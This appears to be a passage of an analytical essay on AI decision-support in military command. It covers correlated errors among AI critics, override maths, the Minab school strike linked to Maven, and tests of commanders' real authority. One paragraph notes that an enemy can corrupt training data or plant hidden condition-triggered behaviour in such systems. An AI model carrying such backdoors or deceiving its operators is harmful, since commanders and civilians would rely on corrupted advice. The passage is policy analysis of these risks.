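Weaker open models' errors were barely correlated with those of the leading models (0.07 on average). Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes. But the weaker models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the mixed panel's majority was slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest models (91.5 versus 93.3 percent). On another set of questions, the mixed panel did better. A weaker model's disagreement is therefore a reason to check the evidence, but it shouldn't count as an equal vote.

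A headquarters could also choose critics by how differently they write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of answers from 38 language models to measure how many patterns they shared. Texts with the same patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately. After a correction for chance, pairs of models whose answers had few patterns in common shared about half as many errors as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of their answers did not predict shared errors. The association was modest, so testing models for shared errors on past questions from the headquarters' own work would be a better guide.

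These experiments all counted wrong answers, but a model ordered to attack an estimate may find a flaw it would have missed when answering the question itself, so correlated errors don't make AI criticism useless. But ordering a model to disagree can't supply missing facts. A critic that saw only the finished report on the Chinese ship would have had little reason to doubt what it said about the cargo, whereas one that also had the ship's manifest could have compared the two. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, worry that shared AI designs reduce the variety of thinking needed to spot deception. With a shared design, an adversary who learns to fool one model may well fool its critics too.

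### A dissent the commander can use

"INR disagrees" or "the AI critic has concerns" gives a commander nothing to do. A useful dissent identifies the assumption in dispute, the evidence that would settle it and the decision it would change. At the river, it might read:

"The staff puts the chance of a crossing within seven days at 70 percent, but Major Reid of the logistics section puts it at 35 percent. The staff assumes that the fuel convoys are supplying an attack, while Major Reid thinks they are filling depots for the autumn exercise, as they did in the last two years. Tonight's drone flight can show whether the fuel is staying in the depots. If it is, the reserve should stay at the road junction."

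This dissent belongs next to the main estimate because their figures fall on opposite sides of the commander's 60 percent threshold. A dissent that wouldn't change the decision could go in an annex. The Israeli unit's warning clearly identified the assumption it disputed, that Hamas wanted quiet. But the officer's published summary of the warning doesn't include what evidence would settle the matter or what the army should do differently.

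A commander can request evidence for and against their own hypothesis, but built-in dissent arrives whether or not anyone wants it. When there is too much of it, people can start to ignore it. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, the critic sometimes repeated itself, and people decided to ignore it. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* proposes that too many objections overload a group and make its decisions worse, but the researchers have not yet tested this. One of their participants thought that if the outcome would be the same anyway, it was better to decide without the AI and save energy.

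An AI critic can help a staff find more mistakes by objecting less often. Suppose a staff produces 50 estimates a month, five of them seriously wrong, and has time to investigate five objections. If the critic objects to all 50 in the same tone, the staff will find one mistake every two months on average. If the critic may object only when it can name an assumption, a test and a decision, it might object to ten estimates, including four of the wrong ones. Investigating five of those ten would find two mistakes a month on average, but the fifth wrong estimate would get no objection.

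Córdova and colleagues used such a limit. Their software rated how helpful each possible intervention would be and stayed silent unless the score exceeded 70 out of 100. They did not compare limits, so the best one is unknown. A fluent model can also fill in the three required points with plausible nonsense. The staff should therefore record how often each critic's objections turn out to be right, and whoever wrote the main estimate should have to answer any objection that could change the decision. Limits on the number of objections should apply only to software, because an objection from an officer who rarely objects is a different kind of warning from one raised by a program that objects every day.

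## What makes a commander's authority real, and how can it be tested?

Any rule that protects a commander's own judgment also makes it easier to reject good advice. If an AI decision-support system is right more often than the commander, those rejections will lead to deaths. A general who dismisses a correct warning on a hunch and leaves a border undefended has exercised authority, but the soldiers there would have been safer under a general who approved every recommendation the system made.

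Armed forces already accept this argument for some machines. When an F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier, the US Navy tells the pilot not to touch the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb better and manual correction makes a crash more likely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) quotes the flight manual's instruction that the pilot "should attempt to remain out of the loop" while watching closely.

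*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) extends the argument to strategy. Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer, expect that the best advice from a strong AI will often look wrong to experienced officers, much as Ulysses Grant's plan to leave his supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear looked wrong to William Sherman in 1863. Grant went ahead with the plan and took the city. A commander who accepts only advice that makes sense to them could lose to an enemy who doesn't require this.

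Vicksburg is a convenient example because Grant's strange plan worked. Plans that failed also looked reckless beforehand, and a commander has to tell the good ones from the bad in advance. Hill and Blair point out that Sherman knew and trusted Grant, but few strategic AI systems have a record that could justify such trust. They propose having several independently developed AIs check each recommendation, as artillery crews fire only when separate calculations match. That would catch some errors, but nine language models can be worth only about two independent votes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than matching calculations from two gun crews.

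### When people make a good system worse

Considerable experimental evidence supports the objection. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. In an example in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people with its help 69 percent and people alone 55 percent.

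*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. People who are good at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust themselves. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes that ability in its mathematical theory of such teams, along with how much human and machine errors overlap.

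Newer systems have not removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update of the meta-analysis, found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results differed so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular headquarters. The shortfall is also slightly overstated, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high.

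A short calculation shows how selective a commander has to be. Let p be the share of the system's recommendations that are right, a the share of wrong ones that the commander overrides, and b the share of right ones that the commander overrides. If each choice is a simple yes or no, so that overriding a wrong recommendation produces the right decision, then

share of right decisions = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a

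This is higher than p, the system's own accuracy, only if

a ÷ b > p ÷ (1 − p)

To correct more errors than they introduce, commanders using a system that is right 80 percent of the time must override wrong recommendations at more than 4 times the rate of right ones. That threshold rises to 9 times at 90 percent accuracy and 49 times at 98 percent, which few people can reach.

If following a wrong recommendation does five times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the required ratio at 90 percent accuracy falls from 9 to 1.8. A commander could then make more mistakes than the software and still do less harm.

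The objection also depends on the system being more accurate, which varies with the task and the weather. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven was about 60 percent accurate at identifying objects and less than 30 percent accurate in adverse conditions, while human analysts were 84 percent accurate. Those figures are too old to describe Maven today, but a headquarters that wants to rely on a system's superior accuracy needs current figures like these for its own questions.

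### What can a commander add?

A commander may know things that the system doesn't, such as that an ally is about to withdraw its troops. The commander may also recognise that conditions have changed since the developers trained the system. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of models that predicted shopping and traffic well until the pandemic changed people's habits in 2020. An enemy that adopts new tactics can make a previously accurate system unreliable just as quickly.

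A commander's private knowledge is a good reason to override the system only if the system lacks it and it matters to the decision. Where secrecy allows, the staff can enter the missing fact and run the analysis again. If the recommendation doesn't change, a commander who still wants to override it should explain why the fact matters more than the system estimated. Overconfident commanders would also claim to know something the system doesn't, so the staff could keep a log of these cases, which would show over time whether overrides made for this reason tend to be good decisions.

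The commander has a stronger claim to authority over aims and acceptable harm, because no forecast can settle them. Suppose a system predicts that a strike has an 80 percent chance of destroying an enemy headquarters and will kill about six civilians. Even if both figures are accurate, they do not establish whether to strike. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, similarly argue that software can correctly identify enemy soldiers as lawful targets yet miss moral reasons for sparing them.

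Wood and Rebera think that nobody can write this moral sensitivity down as rules, since engineers would otherwise have programmed it. But machines might still acquire it, because language models learn a great deal that nobody has written down. The better argument is that the right to choose comes from a government, which gives its commanders limited authority to risk lives for its aims, and a system doesn't gain that authority by forecasting well.

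This reply protects less of the commander's authority than it may seem to. In the river example, the commander's values determine the 60 percent threshold. If the system then estimates a 70 percent chance of attack, the commander may say that the threshold should be higher. But a commander who says the 70 percent estimate is wrong is making a forecast, and rank doesn't make that forecast more accurate.

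The need for someone to answer for the decision is a weaker reason to override the system. The F/A-18 pilot remains responsible during a launch without touching the controls, and a commander can likewise take responsibility for relying on a system with a proven record. It would be perverse to accept more deaths just so that someone had exercised personal judgment. But responsibility requires that the person could have discovered the problem and could have refused, because otherwise their signature only determines whom to blame.

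Finally, an enemy can deceive the system. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists corrupted training data, false sensor readings and hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Peacetime tests provide little evidence about such attacks, because the enemy can choose when to use them.

People fall for deception too, so a human check helps only if it draws on information the enemy hasn't corrupted. Suppose a decoy fools the system and a scout on the ground 30 percent of the time each. If their errors are independent, it fools both only 9 percent of the time. A commander who looks at the same false image on the system's screen may add almost no protection.

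### What the rules require

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. Kahn describes the American approach as ensuring "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase flexible enough to cover a pilot who must keep hands off the stick. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The directive therefore does not apply to a program that suggests a target to a hurried officer, even though it would apply to a weapon that selected the same target itself. The law of armed conflict still binds the officer in both cases.

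They want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that a named person is accountable for each engagement that involves AI recommendations, operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and the system keeps a readable record of its reasoning. With 1,000 targets a day, three stages and ten minutes per review, the reviews would take 500 hours a day, or about 42 officers on 12-hour shifts. A large force could supply that many, but Maven reportedly enabled 20 people to do the targeting work of 2,000, and the reviews alone would need more than twice that number. If the Pentagon adopted the rule without adding the officers, reviewers would mostly sign off on targets without examining them carefully.

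International texts mention the psychological problem more directly. Kahn notes that both the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy and the working text of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons refer to automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, and the UN group's subject is weapons, so advice to commanders is again a side issue. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva gave experts two years to draft international rules on autonomous weapons but left open whether these would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

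Keating recalls that the United States and China said in 2024 that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. China's account said more broadly that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Even in writing, Bessent's version would require little, because an officer who approves a recommendation after three seconds would count as involved.

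Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. According to an opinion piece, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), the Pentagon made Maven a formal, long-term programme in March 2026, by which time there had already been a case of grave harm to civilians. Yet no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after such harm.

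### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the total at 182, according to Egypt Independent. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

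The US military has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an Iranian base. O'Connor reports that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late November. Most of what is known therefore comes from unnamed officials.

Their accounts agree that the central mistake was relying on outdated data. The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and officers at Central Command set the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, The New York Times reported in March. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had the old information and did not compare images over time would have had little reason to doubt the target, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.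 The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note saying the site was a school.

AI's role is less certain. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked this partly to staff cuts. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Semafor's sources, however, blamed people rather than AI.

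The two accounts are compatible, because people could have failed to correct a false label, which Maven then passed on to other people who failed to check it. It is not known whether the staff would have checked more carefully without Maven's recommendation. Investigators could look for evidence by comparing the time officers spent on targets from Maven with the time they spent on similar targets from older lists.

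David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that doesn't settle much, because humans also decided to board the Chinese ship. In both cases, the important question was whether anyone who could refuse knew that the intelligence was bad.

*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays what three sources told CNN: the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, the staff trusted one piece of software too much and also ignored a correct warning from software. Training officers to be more sceptical of computers would have addressed only the first mistake.

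Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The system now re-examines the intelligence behind a target before recommending it, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. Analysts also get more public information about civilian activity, and the military has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. But Maven can't correct the official databases, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The same false label can therefore return in the next list unless a person changes the entry.

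These changes address the mistake that apparently killed the children, so they are more useful than another instruction to be careful. Whether they work depends on how the staff responds to flags. If Maven flags 100 of 1,000 targets and each flag takes half an hour to investigate, the staff needs 50 hours. If only five of the flags reveal a real problem, officers will be tempted to skip flags, as officials reportedly skipped the earlier alerts. The safest rule is that a flagged target comes off the list until a named officer has resolved the flag, though some real military targets will then escape. A note that Maven has re-examined a target could also reassure people too much, given how strongly a sentence about testing affected the West Point cadets.

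Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the result of a decision afterwards, not whether a human or a machine makes it. Such checks are the only way to find out whether commanders' approvals mean anything.

### Why a 2 percent override rate proves nothing

Suppose commanders override 2 percent of a system's recommendations. A critic may call this rubber-stamping, while the supplier says that it shows how good the system is. Here are four invented headquarters, each of which overrode 20 of 1,000 recommendations:

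| Headquarters | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| D | 200 | 4 | 16 | 196 |

The commanders in A judge every recommendation correctly. Those in B reject only good advice, and those in D do no better than if they had rejected 20 recommendations at random. A higher override rate is no better evidence that commanders' authority is real, and commanders given a 10 percent target by their headquarters could meet it by rejecting every tenth recommendation.

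To test whether commanders' authority is real, the headquarters has to measure separately how often they override wrong advice and how often they override right advice. This is hard because somebody can examine what a strike hit, but usually nobody finds out what was at a target the commander rejected. An independent team should therefore investigate the rejected recommendations along with a random sample of the accepted ones.

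For example, the team might investigate all 20 rejected recommendations and find that 15 were wrong. It might also check 100 of the 980 accepted ones and find 10 wrong, which suggests that about 98 of the 980 were wrong. By that estimate, the system made about 113 wrong recommendations, of which commanders overrode 13 percent, and 887 right ones, of which they overrode 0.6 percent. The overall override rate of 2 percent would not show this difference. The commanders' overrides were well chosen and raised the share of right decisions from 88.7 to 89.7 percent. But they still accepted 87 percent of the system's wrong recommendations, so they probably needed more time or better information.

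Counting overrides also misses some of the commander's influence, because a staff that knows its commander's views may drop a bad option before formally recommending it. The log should therefore include options that the staff withdrew because of the commander's questions.

### Planting errors in exercises

Serious errors may be too rare in real operations to measure, and their outcomes may take too long to appear. In an exercise, the organisers can plant errors and know the right answer. They might give a building a label that is five years out of date, count one intercept as two reports, or leave the option of waiting off the list. Somebody in the headquarters must have a realistic way to discover each error, because otherwise finding it would depend only on luck.

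The organisers should also include sound recommendations that look odd, since a commander who rejects everything surprising would otherwise get a perfect score. Suppose a commander sees 40 recommendations, ten of them with planted errors, and overrides seven of the ten bad ones and three of the 30 good ones. The override rates are 70 and 10 percent, a ratio of 7. If the real system is right 80 percent of the time, overrides improve accuracy only when this ratio exceeds 4, and this commander would raise accuracy to 86 percent. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, the same commander would lower accuracy to 88 percent. The test result therefore applies to a commander using a particular system, and a software update is a reason to repeat the test.

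Ten planted errors are too few to judge one commander by. A commander who catches eight of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent, and one who catches none could have a rate of about 25 percent. It makes more sense to pool results across a headquarters and record who caught each error. If analysts catch most of the errors and commanders catch none of the rest, the commander's approval adds little protection, even though the headquarters as a whole does well.

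People in an exercise also expect tricks, so they are probably more alert than they would be on the tenth night of a war. Organisers can make them less suspicious by planting few errors and spreading them over long exercises that have another stated purpose. Even then, the detection rate is best treated as an upper limit on what to expect in war.

A different test measures how much the recommendation influences officers. The organisers give officers the same decision about the river but randomly vary whether the evidence of an attack is strong or weak and whether the system recommends reinforcing or holding back. Suppose strong evidence raises the share who reinforce by 10 percentage points, and a recommendation to reinforce raises it by 50. Some of that 50-point increase may be reasonable if the system has a good record. But if the recommendation affects officers' choices five times as much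 as the evidence does, they are hardly making their own decisions.

### Time, reasons and the power to refuse

Time per decision is easy to misread. The average time between strikes on the first day in Iran, for example, is a poor measure of how long anybody spent on the school, because planners had probably chosen many of the targets in advance. A headquarters should record when an officer opened each recommendation, when they approved it and how long the most important check would have taken. If comparing old and new satellite images takes 15 minutes and the officer approved the recommendation two minutes after opening it, the officer could not have made that check.

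The average time per recommendation also doesn't show how officers divide their time. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgment as a finite resource. An officer with 400 recommendations in a 12-hour shift has 108 seconds for each. If the officer spends 30 seconds on each of 380 routine ones, more than 26 minutes remain for each of the other 20. The average is the same, but the officer now has time to call the unit that supplied the report. This works only if officers can recognise which 20 need the time, and the planted errors would show whether they can.

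Another sign of real authority is being able to state the case against the chosen option. After the decision, an examiner can close the screen and ask the commander for the best reason not to go ahead and the fact that would reverse the decision. At the river, a good answer might be: "The convoys may be filling depots for an exercise. If tonight's pictures show the fuel still there, I will recall the brigade." Repeating the one drawback the software listed would be a poor answer. An articulate officer may pass this test without being any better at catching errors, and Ghosh and colleagues found no clear benefit in their experiment from asking people for objections. Examiners therefore need to compare the answers with how the same officer handles planted errors.

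The examiner asks the commander for the case against the plan, not for an explanation of why it works. This answers an objection Hill and Blair might raise, that the test would penalise a commander for following a brilliant plan that no human can explain. Sherman, for example, understood the case against Grant's plan well. A commander who knows the danger in a strange plan can at least watch for signs that it is going wrong.

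The commander must also be able to refuse while refusal still has an effect. For each kind of operation, an exercise can establish the last moment when an order to stop would reach the people carrying out the operation, and whether the doubtful information usually reaches the commander before then. Examiners should also look at what happens to officers who refuse. Most officers will learn to approve recommendations if rejecting sound advice damages a career but approving bad advice is excused as following the system.

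Georgetown's CSET recommends formal examinations for people who operate these systems in lethal operations, regular certification of their units, and records of software flaws and user mistakes. The tests above could be part of that certification and should include the commander as well as the operators. If a headquarters fails, it can slow the flow of recommendations, add reviewers or stop using the system for that kind of decision. If a headquarters repeatedly finds that commanders reject good advice about incoming missiles and catch almost no errors, it should let the system act within limits the commander has set in advance.
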